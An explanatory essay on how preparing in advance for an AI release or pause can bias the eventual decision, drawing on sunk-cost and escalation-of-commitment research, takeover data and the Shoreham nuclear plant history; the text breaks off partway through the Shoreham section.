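# How preparing for a contingent AI decision shifts the decision itself

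## What a contingent decision is and how preparing for it can change it

AI companies and governments do much of the work for a decision before they make it. A company gets a new model ready for release while its staff are still testing it. A government can draw up plans for halting AI development before it decides whether anyone should halt. They usually prepare early so that they can act within days when the time comes. But the work costs money and raises expectations, so the choice they eventually face may differ from the one they started with.

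Suppose a company schedules a model launch for mid-May. It rents computing capacity, briefs its largest customers and writes the announcement. In the last week of April, its safety team runs the final tests. Officially, a bad result would stop the launch, but would the company actually stop it after all that preparation? Critics raised this question about OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024, and it arises whenever people prepare for one outcome while the decision is officially still open.

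A *contingent decision* is a choice that someone leaves open until they learn whether a later condition holds or what later evidence shows. *Preparation* is work done before the decision so that one of the options can be carried out quickly or easily. Booking a launch, for example, makes it easier to launch but not to hold back. People can also prepare to stop, and *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one way to do it. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They study the findings, add safeguards, and resume only if they reach set safety thresholds. The scheme fixes in advance what happens after a failed test, whereas a company with a launch date may never have said which result would change that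 date.

### Undoing a decision

How much preparation matters depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the decision. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that in a narrow sense nothing can be reversed, because time runs one way. A couple who divorce, for example, have still been married. He finds it more useful to ask what it costs to reverse an effect. Reversibility is then a matter of degree, and it also matters who pays.

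A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such a release as irrevocable. It also describes staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and monitors how people adopt the model.

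Switching a model off can hurt people too. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) covers what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could restore or compensate for after they act. One of its examples is an edited file. Restoring a saved copy brings back the old version but can erase a colleague's later work. Withdrawing a model can similarly undo the work of customers who have built products on it. Stopping before release has lasting effects as well. A company that cancels a May launch can't recover the lost time, and a rival may have the customers by June. Sunstein makes the same point about climate regulation, which can cause one irreversible loss while preventing another.

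Theory also gives a reason to expect earlier commitments to affect most the decisions that are hardest to undo. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costlier "pivots", such as a new base model. In the model, debt doesn't affect when the firm patches as long as patches are easy to reverse. Debt can distort when the firm pivots, but only up to a limit that depends on the cost of reversing the pivot. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real firms, but it suggests watching big releases more closely than weekly updates.

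### Sunk costs, options and lock-in

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover, whatever they choose next. Often only part of a budget is sunk. If the company can sublet the servers it rented for the launch, that money is not sunk, but the hours spent on the announcement are. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer state the textbook rule that sunk costs should not affect current decisions. People often break this rule in experiments and in business.

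*Option value* is the value of being able, but not obliged, to act later, after learning more. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farming or keep it. Waiting and then clearing the forest is worth 140 whatever the government learns. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, and 60 if it does not. A government that waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, while one that clears it at once loses the chance of the 320. Waiting has this advantage only if the government can learn more in the meantime.

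Some things about AI can be learned only by going ahead with it. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), separates learning by doing, where scaling up a technology shows what it does, from learning by waiting, where its effects become clear with time alone. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in the model can scale a technology back down, but waiting delays the gains. When a firm does not bear all the harm it may cause, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the firm may scale and adjusting the cap as information arrives. Holding back now preserves the option of halting later. The paper also shows that, among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one a regulator would still have reason to keep at every later point.

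Even so, an early pause is not necessarily the best one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause in AI development with a later one of the same length. Findings from an early pause protect more of the development that follows. But stronger models can make safety research more productive, and early findings may become less useful as the systems change. The better timing depends on the size of these effects and on how much risk builds up during the wait.

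Options can also close gradually, without anyone deciding to close them. In *path dependence*, early steps increase the benefit of further steps in the same direction. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix of colors settles down, but it can settle almost anywhere, and the first few draws influence the result most. In politics and business, switching to an alternative similarly becomes harder with each step. The result may be *lock-in*, where contracts, debts, users or interest groups make a path hard to leave, whatever anyone believes about its merits.

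*Momentum* is the part of a shift toward the prepared option that better information and lower remaining costs do not justify. It may come from bias in the people deciding or from lock-in created by the preparation, such as a signed contract. Changing the decision-maker can help against bias but does not alter the contract.

### Five links between preparing and going ahead

The simplest way preparation can change a decision is by lowering the remaining cost. Once a company has paid for the servers and the announcement, releasing the model costs less than it did in January. A company that goes ahead for this reason is considering only the bills still to come, so it isn't making the sunk-cost error. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the company goes ahead after spending a lot.

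Preparation also yields information. A trial run shows whether the safeguards hold up under load, and the result can as easily be bad as good. Past spending can be informative too. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, consider an investor who no longer remembers all the reasons for starting a project. A high initial price is then a clue that the prospects looked good at the time. In their experiment, subjects with constrained memory grew more eager to finish when they had spent more, while the other subjects grew less eager. Something similar could happen at a company where the executive who approved a project has left and the successor has only the budget as a record. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, add that a rational person might also respond to past spending because of reputation or limits on money or time. So a company that continues a project because it has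 already spent a lot on it is not necessarily making a mistake.

But planning may change the judgment of the people who plan. *Mindset Theory* (Gollwitzer and Keller, 2016) reviews experiments in which one group weighs whether to act on an unresolved personal problem while another plans when, where and how to carry out a project. The planners judge success more likely, give the pros more weight than the cons, and pay less attention to incidental information. The effect carries over to unrelated tasks. In one such test, reported in full in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior* (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2017), participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump and losing that balloon's earnings if it burst. Planners made about eight more pumps per balloon. They burst more balloons but also earned more money, so their greater risk-taking was not simply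 an error.

The planners in these experiments were working on projects they had already chosen, so the findings may not fully apply to a company that has yet to decide. *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior* (Armor and Taylor, 2003) describes a situation closer to the company's. Participants who only imagined carrying out a plan for a task still expected more of it than people who weighed its merits, and they also performed better. When the outcome depends on effort, optimism may help produce the success people expect, but a launch team's enthusiasm does not make a finished model any safer. All these subjects were also individuals, whereas a release usually goes through several people who can disagree.

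Preparation can also make a project harder to stop by creating contracts and groups of people who want it to continue. Customers plan around the date, suppliers want their fees, and managers are identified with the project. Sometimes people prepare for this very reason, to settle the decision early without having to win the argument. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted new plants under construction before opponents could challenge the license. By then, he expected, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop them.

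Alternatively, preparation may have no effect on the decision. Companies that book launches mostly intend to launch already, so they would go ahead more often than others even if booking changed nothing. Comparing prepared and unprepared companies therefore gives only weak evidence of an effect. Better evidence would come from cases where chance or an unrelated requirement led someone to prepare, or where different people prepared and decided. Experiments can assign preparation at random, though with much smaller stakes.

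Being ready can also delay action. This worry is stated most clearly in the dispute over solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. When scientists at Harvard planned a small outdoor experiment, opponents called it a first step on a slippery slope toward use and said it would create a "moral hazard" by distracting people from cutting emissions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* reports both objections and rejects them, arguing that blocking research increases the risks. The first objection resembles the links above, in that the prepared option gets too much use. The second describes a *reassurance effect*, in which people put off acting because a remedy seems to be available.

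The same could happen with a plan for halting AI development. A government that has one may let training runs continue for longer because it believes it can step in at any time. Some of that confidence is reasonable, since a stop that works at short notice reduces the need to stop early, but it is dangerous to rely on a plan that nobody has tried.

The geoengineering debate has so far produced more argument than measurement. *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* answers the slippery-slope objection by arguing that research need not lead inexorably to use, and that use would not always be wrong. In *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, Tang (2023) thinks research could start a slide toward use but finds that few people have studied how. He distinguishes lock-ins from feedback loops and considers a short-term lock-in the lesser evil.

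### How far the bar should move

A small calculation shows how much of a shift lower costs can justify. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them at a real company. Suppose releasing a model is worth +100 if it is safe and −300 if it is not. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe and *c* the cost still to pay before release. Releasing then brings 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) − *c* on average, while cancelling brings zero. Release pays when

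*p* > (300 + *c*) / 400.

With a remaining cost of 40, the company should be more than 85% sure that the model is safe before releasing it. Preparation that cuts the remaining cost to 10 lowers that threshold to 77.5%. On these numbers, a company that said in January that it needed 85% and, after this preparation, releases at 80% in May has calculated correctly both times, even though it looks as if it has lowered its standards.

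Now suppose that abandoning the launch would feel to the executives like a loss of 20, because of the wasted work or the embarrassment. They compare releasing with −20 instead of zero, so the probability of safety they require drops to 72.5%. A real cancellation fee of 20, owed to a supplier, would lower it to the same figure. An outsider who sees the company release a model that is 75% likely to be safe cannot tell from the release alone whether bias or a contract led to it. The outsider might find out from the contract, or from a second opinion by someone who had no part in the preparation. Told about all the real costs, that person would still release the model if there were a fee, but would cancel if the executives only felt a loss.

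Even the fee is a good reason to change the bar only from the company's point of view. For society as a whole, the fee is just a transfer to the supplier, so the bar should have stayed at 77.5%. The company's bar differs more from society's if other people bear part of the harm. If only half of the 300 falls on the company, its own bar after preparation is 64%, even with no bias and no fee.

### When momentum uses up the option

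Whether the company should prepare depends on what it will do if the safety tests come back bad. Suppose preparation costs 30 and leaves another 10 to pay on release. The tests come back good with probability 0.6. The model is 95% likely to be safe after a good result and 60% likely after a bad one. Releasing is worth 95 − 15 − 10 = 70 after a good result. After a bad one it is worth 60 − 120 − 10 = −70, so the company should cancel. If it always cancels after a bad result, preparing is worth 0.6 × 70 − 30 = 12.

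Suppose instead that the company overrides bad news with probability *m*. Bad news arrives four times in ten and each override costs 70, so the value of preparing falls to 12 − 28*m*. When *m* is about 0.43, the company does no better on average than if it had never started, and when *m* is 1, it loses 16 on average. The ability to stop is therefore worth 28, more than the 12 the whole project is worth. A cancellation fee also reduces the value, even if the company always stops after bad news. A fee of 20, paid in four cases out of ten, lowers it from 12 to 4.

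With the same numbers, even an unbiased company can end up with a release it would never have chosen at the outset. Before the tests, the model is 81% likely to be safe. That is below the 85% bar, so a company that had to commit then would decline. Once it has prepared, the bar is 77.5%. If there were then no time to run the tests, releasing would make money from that point on, even though the venture as a whole loses money.

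A company that tested first and prepared only after a good result would make 24, twice as much as if it prepared early, because it would never waste the 30 it spends on preparation. Preparing early is better only if the delay would cost more than 20 in the cases where the model is good. It may well cost that much in a race between companies, but the company should estimate the cost before booking the launch.

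Managers who value projects in this way usually set *m* = 0, an assumption that Adner and Levinthal (2004) dispute in *What Is Not a Real Option*. A real option is an investment that gives a firm the right to continue later without obliging it to, and they argue that its flexibility lies entirely in the possibility of abandoning it. Paying in installments does not protect a firm that never stops paying. They give several reasons why firms keep paying. Top executives hold many options and can let one go, but a project's manager is, in their phrase, "being the option", with a career tied to the project. Many projects also have no expiry date. At one technology firm, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that everyone agreed should end but that kept getting reprieves. Adner and Levinthal conclude that the original valuation can be quite misleading when abandonment is unlikely or late,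 and that firms have to guard against "the natural momentum that builds up around hopeful activity".

A reply in the same journal, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that firms are less prone to this than Adner and Levinthal fear. It holds that escalation of commitment, which means continuing a project after the evidence has turned against it, is mainly a problem outside unregulated for-profit organizations. If so, there is less reason to worry about private AI companies than about governments. But a firm's incentive to drop a bad project comes only from the losses it would bear itself, and much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on other people.

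Adner and Levinthal propose fixing milestones and strict deadlines at the start, even though the firm will sometimes kill a project that had unexpectedly led somewhere useful. They think such rules are necessary because nobody can prove that a project has failed, since it might still work with more time or another approach. Safety tests raise the same difficulty. A company that gets a bad result can adjust the model and retest it until it passes. The company has then neither obeyed the first result nor overridden it, so an outsider estimating *m* would not know how to count the case.

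## Sunk costs and nearly finished projects: laboratory experiments and company takeovers

Researchers have put people in a similar position since the 1970s, usually by describing a project that is going badly and asking whether they would put more money into it. Those who say yes show escalation of commitment. They may be reacting to the money they have spent, but they may also want to have been right, feel that they are nearly finished, or worry about what others will think. For a company preparing a launch, expensive preparation is the main danger if people continue because of what they have spent. But if they continue because they are nearly finished, a cheap launch plan that is almost complete could be harder to drop than an expensive one that has barely begun.

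### Responsibility for the first decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some students gave 10 million dollars to one of its two divisions, read figures for the following five years, and then divided another 20 million between the two. Others read the figures and made only the second decision, after being told that another financial officer had made the first. Staw also varied the figures so that the division given the 10 million either returned to profit while the other declined, or declined further while the other improved.

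The students gave more money to the division originally chosen after bad results than after good ones, even though a division that keeps declining is usually a poor investment. They gave the most when they had made the original choice themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since adding money let people keep believing they had been right the first time.

The result has not held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 people and the same materials. On average, participants gave these amounts, in millions of dollars, to the division that had received the first 10 million:

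| | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first decision themselves | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Took over from someone else | 9.02 | 6.99 |

People who had made the first decision gave more to the division they had chosen, as in Staw's 1976 experiment. But participants gave more after good results, the opposite of what Staw found, and responsibility for the first decision did not matter more after bad results. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the new money. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, had already tried the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants invested more in the more promising projects.

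The effect of responsibility, which survived in the larger table, may not be a bias. People who made the first decision chose the division they thought better. The others got a division at random, and some of them would have picked the other one. People who still hold their original opinion will favor the division they chose, whether or not they feel a need to defend their choice. This explanation works less well for Staw's original data, where responsibility mattered most after bad news, but neither repetition found that pattern. Similarly, if an executive schedules a launch because she believes in the model, and still leans toward releasing it after a mixed test result, she may be defending her decision or may just still believe in the model.

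### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer varied the money instead of the responsibility. In their best-known question, students imagined running an airline that had invested 10 million dollars in a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, and much faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the funds to finish their own plane. Other students read that an employee had just suggested building such a plane with the company's last million dollars. With the rival's plane already on the market, only 10 of 60 would have funded the project. In a version where the employee's plane would cost 10 million dollars, 10 of 60 students again chose to fund it.

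Students who had invested in the plane also gave it a better chance of financial success, 41% on average against 34% in the group that had not invested. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. When the question was about a company the students did not imagine running, fewer wanted to finish the plane, though 37 of 58 still did.

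Why would money that is gone make anyone want to spend more? Arkes and Blumer drew part of their answer from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. On this account each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot hardly feels a bit more. A made-up example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose that losing *x* dollars feels as bad as √*x*, and that gaining *x* feels as good as √*x*. A bet costs 10 and has an 8% chance of paying 100, so it loses 2 on average. Someone starting fresh values it at

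0.08 × √90 − 0.92 × √10 ≈ −2.15,

which is worse than the zero they get by declining. Someone who is already down 100, and who counts the bet as part of the same project, will feel −√100 = −10 if they stop. If they take the bet, they can expect

−0.08 × √10 − 0.92 × √110 ≈ −9.90.

This is slightly better, so they take a bet that they would have refused at the start.

Prospect theory does not explain why people find a certain loss so painful. Arkes and Blumer thought that people dislike looking wasteful. To test this, they asked students to imagine two identical TV dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other for $5. A guest has canceled, and one dinner has to go in the trash. Most of the 89 students had no preference. About a quarter did, even though the dinners differed only in price, and 21 of those 23 students would have eaten the $5 dinner.

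Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions is closer to a decision that is still open. Students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then found out that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or resell either ticket, and they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer took this as one of their purest demonstrations of the sunk cost effect. They later told other students that a radio station was offering them either trip as a prize, and that they would prefer Wisconsin. These students had paid nothing, but 44 of 86 still chose the $100 trip, nearly the same proportion. Perhaps people took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though the question said they would prefer the cheaper one.

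Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski's *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (2025) raises this objection to Arkes and Blumer's field experiment as well. A ticket seller at Ohio University's theater randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full $15 or gave them $2 or $7 off. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ reliably over the last five plays. With only 54 people in the analysis, the early difference was significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction. Buyers may also have inferred something about the plays from the price. The experiment is famous partly because it used real money, but it only weakly supports a general law.

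### Being nearly finished

The radar plane experiment has a different problem, because the company that has spent 10 million has also completed nine tenths of the project. Someone might want to finish it because of the money or because so little is left to do. The control group can't separate these reasons, since its company has neither spent nor built anything. A cleaner comparison would include a company that received a nearly finished plane as a gift, or one that had spent most of its budget but built little.

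When a project keeps to its budget, nobody can separate these influences by watching what people do. If the whole project costs *T* and a fraction *f* of it is done, the company has spent *fT* and still has to pay (1 − *f*)*T*. As *f* rises, spending goes up, the remaining cost goes down and the finish gets closer. For example, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) report in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that Garland (1990) found people's willingness to continue rose in a straight line with the share of the budget spent. In a project that is going to plan, that is also the share of the work done.

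Conlon and Garland (1993) told people how much a research and development project had cost so far and how complete it was, and varied the two independently. Completion seemed to drive the decision to keep investing. Conlon and Garland repeated and extended the experiment in *Too Close to Quit* (1998) with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. In all these groups, completion strongly affected whether people intended to invest, and there was no sign of the usual sunk cost effect. The *completion effect* is this tendency to continue a project because it is nearly finished, regardless of how much has been spent on it. Several other researchers, including Boehne and Paese (2000), have also argued that studies of sunk costs often confound completion with money spent.

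However, finishing a nearly complete project is often the right decision. Suppose a company has spent 9 million on a product, needs another million to finish it and can then sell it for 2 million. The project as a whole loses 8 million, but finishing it still brings in a million more than stopping. To show that being close to completion misleads people, an experimenter has to tell them what the finished project is worth. If it will sell for half a million, spending the last million is a mistake, and would be even if the first 9 million had been a gift. The airline students knew only that a better plane was on the market, not what their own would sell for, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong the 41 who wanted to finish were.

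A frontier model awaiting its last safety tests is in much the same state as the radar plane. The company has done nearly all the work and spent nearly all the money, so both effects would push it toward release, in addition to the legitimate reason that finishing would cost little. Early preparation is different, because a company can spend a great deal on it while the product is still far from finished. If Garland and Conlon are right, people should find it fairly easy to abandon a project at that stage, even after a large investment.

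### How large the effect is, and what happens with real money

Two teams have pooled the experiments on escalation. One of them, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), reviewed its proposed causes across more than 160 studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, they found strong evidence that people who have already put in money or time escalate more.

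Roth and colleagues concentrated on sunk costs of money. They calculated 100 effect sizes from experiments published between 1976 and 2013, using Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with high sunk costs were 0.50 standard deviations more inclined to stick with the option they had paid for than people with low ones. This means a typical person with high sunk costs is more inclined to continue than about 69% of people with low ones. The individual results varied far more than chance would produce, so the average doesn't describe any particular situation very well.

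Roth and colleagues also divided the experiments by the kind of decision. In a *progress decision*, someone chooses whether to pay more to finish a project that brings no benefit until it is done, as with the radar plane. In a *utilization decision*, someone has already paid in full and chooses whether, or how much, to use what they bought, as with the ski trip. The average effect was 0.44 for progress decisions and 0.58 for utilization decisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People felt less bound to use something the longer ago they had paid for it, but in ongoing projects the effect was larger when more time had passed between decisions.

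These averages probably overstate the effect of spending itself on progress decisions, because Roth and colleagues had to use the published results, including any part due to completion. Most of the experiments also used imaginary scenarios, and many used students. Knowing economics did not reliably protect people. In one of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, about a third of students chose the more expensive ski trip whether or not they had studied economics, even when their economics professor handed out the question. For ongoing projects, though, Roth and colleagues had only three samples of people outside universities who were used to making economic decisions.

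The effect looks different when people can lose real money. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020), participants made an initial investment and then decided whether to pay again to continue. The more they had invested, the less likely they were to continue. The same researchers found the usual effect with hypothetical scenarios, so the difference probably comes from the task rather than the participants. They suggest that people may judge the project separately from the rest of their money and become more cautious once it has cost them a lot. Loss aversion, which makes losses weigh more than equal gains, could also explain the result. Participants in Baliga and Ely's experiment who could remember why they had started were also less eager to finish when they had spent more.

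Other experiments with real stakes have found small effects or none. Friedman and colleagues (2007) created a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. The players largely ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to keep digging. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold households a water purification solution at different prices and found no evidence that those who paid more used it more.

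Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspected that such studies had missed the effect because they relied on discounts. Buyers who get a discount may feel they have gained, and so have no loss to make up for. In their experiment, 1,806 people agreed to buy a ticket to a paid counting task and only then learned whether it cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. They knew the possible prices in advance, so they could infer nothing about the task from the one they drew. Paying $2 more made people play 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations, less than a sixth of Roth's average for utilization decisions, and its statistical significance was borderline. A second experiment, on YouTube, varied how long viewers had to wait before they could skip an advertisement. Those who waited longer did not watch more of the videos overall, and more of them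 left before the video began.

Some evidence points the other way. In Roth's data on ongoing projects, effects were larger in surveys and field studies than in imaginary scenarios, although few of these studies had real economic consequences. Martens and Orzen (2021) used a two-stage investment like Staw's. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe this line of work as finding that people were more likely to make the second investment after the first had turned out badly. Martens and Orzen attribute their own findings to a mixture of prospect theory and self-justification. However, these experiments varied whether the first investment succeeded, not how much people had spent. Both results could therefore be right, with Negrini's participants reacting cautiously to a large expense and Martens and Orzen's trying to make up for a failure.

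The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the textbook one. People often say they would continue a project because of what it has cost, but they do so much less when their own money is at stake, and sometimes they do the reverse. AI executives deciding on a launch don't exactly fit either case. Their stakes are real, but most of the money belongs to investors, and other people would bear much of the harm from an unsafe model. Hamzagic and colleagues (2020) found a smaller sunk cost effect when continuing would harm others. That is mildly reassuring about safety decisions, provided that the people deciding see harm as a likely result of going ahead, which a team that has persuaded itself its model is safe would not.

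### Takeovers that cost more than planned

The effect of sunk costs is harder to show in real companies. A company that pays a high price for a business probably thinks highly of it, and may keep it longer for that reason alone. If so, companies would keep expensive purchases longer than cheap ones even if every manager ignored sunk costs. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) got around this problem by finding purchases whose price changed after the buyer had committed to them.

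Companies often pay for a takeover with their own shares. In many of these deals, the contract fixes the number of shares, so the cost in dollars depends on the share price on the day the deal closes, about three and a half months later on average. Suppose a company agrees to buy a business for 10 million shares when they trade at $10, a cost of $100 million. If a rising stock market then takes the shares to $10.85 by closing, the company will pay $108.5 million for the same business. Nobody at the company decided to pay the extra $8.5 million, so it is not evidence of how much they wanted the deal.

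The company's own share price might still move for reasons connected to the takeover, such as investors liking the plan, so Guenzel used only the part of the change that came from the market as a whole. He compared takeovers from the same year that happened to close after different market movements, and looked at how often the buyers later sold the businesses. His main sample contains 279 acquisitions that American companies later sold off completely, and similar ones they kept. The median deal was worth $99 million.

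Buyers who had ended up paying more were slower to sell. Guenzel compared price changes at the 25th and 75th percentiles, which differed by 8.5 percentage points in market returns. The larger increase lowered the rate at which companies sold the business by 8 to 9%. One would expect about the same difference if the company's shares had risen from the 50th to the 65th percentile of annual performance.

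The price changes might have affected later sales in some other way, for instance because a rising market also improved the prospects of the acquired business. Guenzel tested this with market movements that did not change what the buyer paid. These happened either after the deal had closed, or before closing in deals where the contract fixed the dollar price and adjusted the number of shares instead. Neither kind predicted later sales. Companies also very rarely withdrew after a market rise, so the result is unlikely to come from buyers backing out of weaker deals and leaving only the best ones in the sample.

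The effect was strongest while the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in charge, and it shrank by 30 to 50% after that person left. Earlier research had found that companies sell acquired businesses more readily under a new chief executive, but that may be because the new person has different plans or a different opinion of the business. Guenzel's result is more specific because it concerns an accidental increase in cost. A successor can read the same accounts but has much less reason to feel that the money was theirs. At least half of the effect remained under successors, so replacing the person who made the decision would not have removed it.

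Chief executives might also hold on to expensive acquisitions because they expect the board to blame them for selling at a loss. If so, the effect should have been stronger among younger executives, who have longer careers to protect, but Guenzel found no sign of this. The effect was weaker at companies that were short of money, perhaps because they could not afford to keep a bad business. He could not work out exactly what the delays cost, but companies performed poorly between the date he estimated they would have sold without the price increase and the date they actually sold.

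By the time a company considers selling a business it took over, the acquisition is complete, so being nearly finished cannot be the reason for keeping it, as it could be in the experiments with planes and research projects. Guenzel's evidence therefore suggests that spending can matter by itself, at least for experienced managers making large decisions, even though Garland and Conlon found no such effect among bank managers. The chief executives Guenzel studied had spent real money and had years to think about it. The effect is modest, however, and a company with good reasons to sell would usually have sold anyway.

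### Why other people may reward escalation

Sticking with a failing project can also benefit the person who does it. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments that recruited 3,888 people and analyzed the answers of the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks. In the first, participants read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive stopped. Participants judged the executive who finished to be more honest and better-intentioned, but saw less of a difference in competence.

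In the second experiment, participants acted on this opinion with money. Each could send part of a small bonus to someone who had supposedly faced the same decision. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their money to people who had continued the project and 47% to people who had abandoned it. In the third experiment, people who chose to continue returned 35% of what they received, compared with 31% for those who did not, which suggests that the trust was justified. They were no more likely to continue when others could see their decision, so they do not seem to have done it to impress anyone. Dorison and colleagues think that people may have absorbed long ago how others judge those who give up.

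An individual manager can therefore benefit from continuing a project that is not worthwhile in itself. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) likewise argues that sticking with a past decision can create stability. But whether reputation favors continuing depends on what people expected. Everyone in these experiments had started a project, and none had promised to stop it under certain conditions. If a company has publicly said that it will hold back any model that fails its safety tests, holding one back keeps its word, so the same respect for consistency might make stopping easier.

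### From continuing a project to preparing for a choice

Nearly all of these people had already made a decision when they funded the division, started the plane or bought the business, and the question was whether to reverse it. A company that prepares a launch while it waits for test results has not decided yet, at least officially. If it prepared on the understanding that a bad result would end the matter, canceling does not mean that anyone was wrong to prepare. Its executives should have less to justify, and so less reason to escalate. But if they had privately decided in January to launch, a bad result in April puts them in the same position as Staw's students.

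The kind of preparation may also matter. A half-built data center resembles the projects in Roth's progress decisions because it is useless to its owner until someone pays to finish it, and the pressure to finish it may grow over the years. A finished plan for pausing AI development is more like a ticket that its owner has already bought and only has to decide whether to use. In Roth's data, the pressure to use such purchases faded with time, so an unused pause plan might create little pressure to pause, especially if it cost little to draw up. However, this extrapolates from theater seats and ski trips, and ticket owners generally want to use their tickets, while most people who draw up emergency plans hope they will never have to use them.

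The optimism that Arkes and Blumer measured may matter more to a contingent decision than the willingness to spend. Students who had invested in the plane put its chance of success seven percentage points higher than those who had not. When a release depends on test results, someone has to judge what the results mean, and a shift of that size could change the decision. In the earlier example of a prepared launch, the company needed to be more than 77.5% sure that its model was safe. If its staff would otherwise have estimated 72%, the extra seven points would raise that to 79%, and they would release the model while sincerely believing that they had applied the rule. Students guessing at the sales of an imaginary plane are poor evidence of how much a safety team's estimate would shift, or whether it would at all. But a company that watched only for people openly overriding a test would miss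 this kind of error.

An experiment could test the effect of preparation much more directly. Participants would learn at the start that they may launch a product only if a later signal is good enough, and that they will lose real money if they launch a bad one. The experimenter would then randomly vary how much they pay to prepare and how much of the preparation they finish, while keeping the remaining cost the same for everyone. Some groups would prepare to launch the product and others to withdraw it. If the launch groups accepted weaker signals than the withdrawal groups, the preparation itself would have changed the decision. The experimenter could also ask participants how likely the product was to be good, and pay them for accurate answers, to find out whether the bias lay in reading the signal or in acting on it.

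## The Shoreham nuclear plant: how a building project became hard to stop

Shoreham, a nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York, is one of the best-known cases of escalation outside the laboratory. When the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in 1965, it was expected to cost about $70 million. In 1989 LILCO agreed to give up the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never supplied electricity commercially. For most of that time, the decision whether to run the plant was officially still open. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it, so LILCO built nearly the whole plant before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ruled on whether it could run.

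### From $70 million to $5.6 billion

The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) gives a detailed record of LILCO's estimates:

| Year | Estimated cost | Size | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65–75 million | not yet chosen | not given |
| 1967 | $124 million | 540 megawatts | spring 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million | 820 megawatts | 1975 |
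| 1973 | $560 million | 820 megawatts | 1977 |

LILCO finished major construction in 1983, and the final cost was $5.6 billion. Per megawatt, that is about 30 times the 1967 estimate. Consumer prices roughly tripled in the meantime, so the increase after inflation was about tenfold. About $2 billion of the total was the cost of borrowing.

Other accounts give different figures. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) dates the announcement to 1966. The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991) puts the cost at $5.5 billion and substantial completion in 1984. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* says federal authorities approved construction in 1970, but the NRC (1983) dates the permit to April 12, 1973. These differences matter little. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009)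 makes a more serious error in saying that the plant was decommissioned in 1983, because LILCO spent the next six years trying to get permission to run it.

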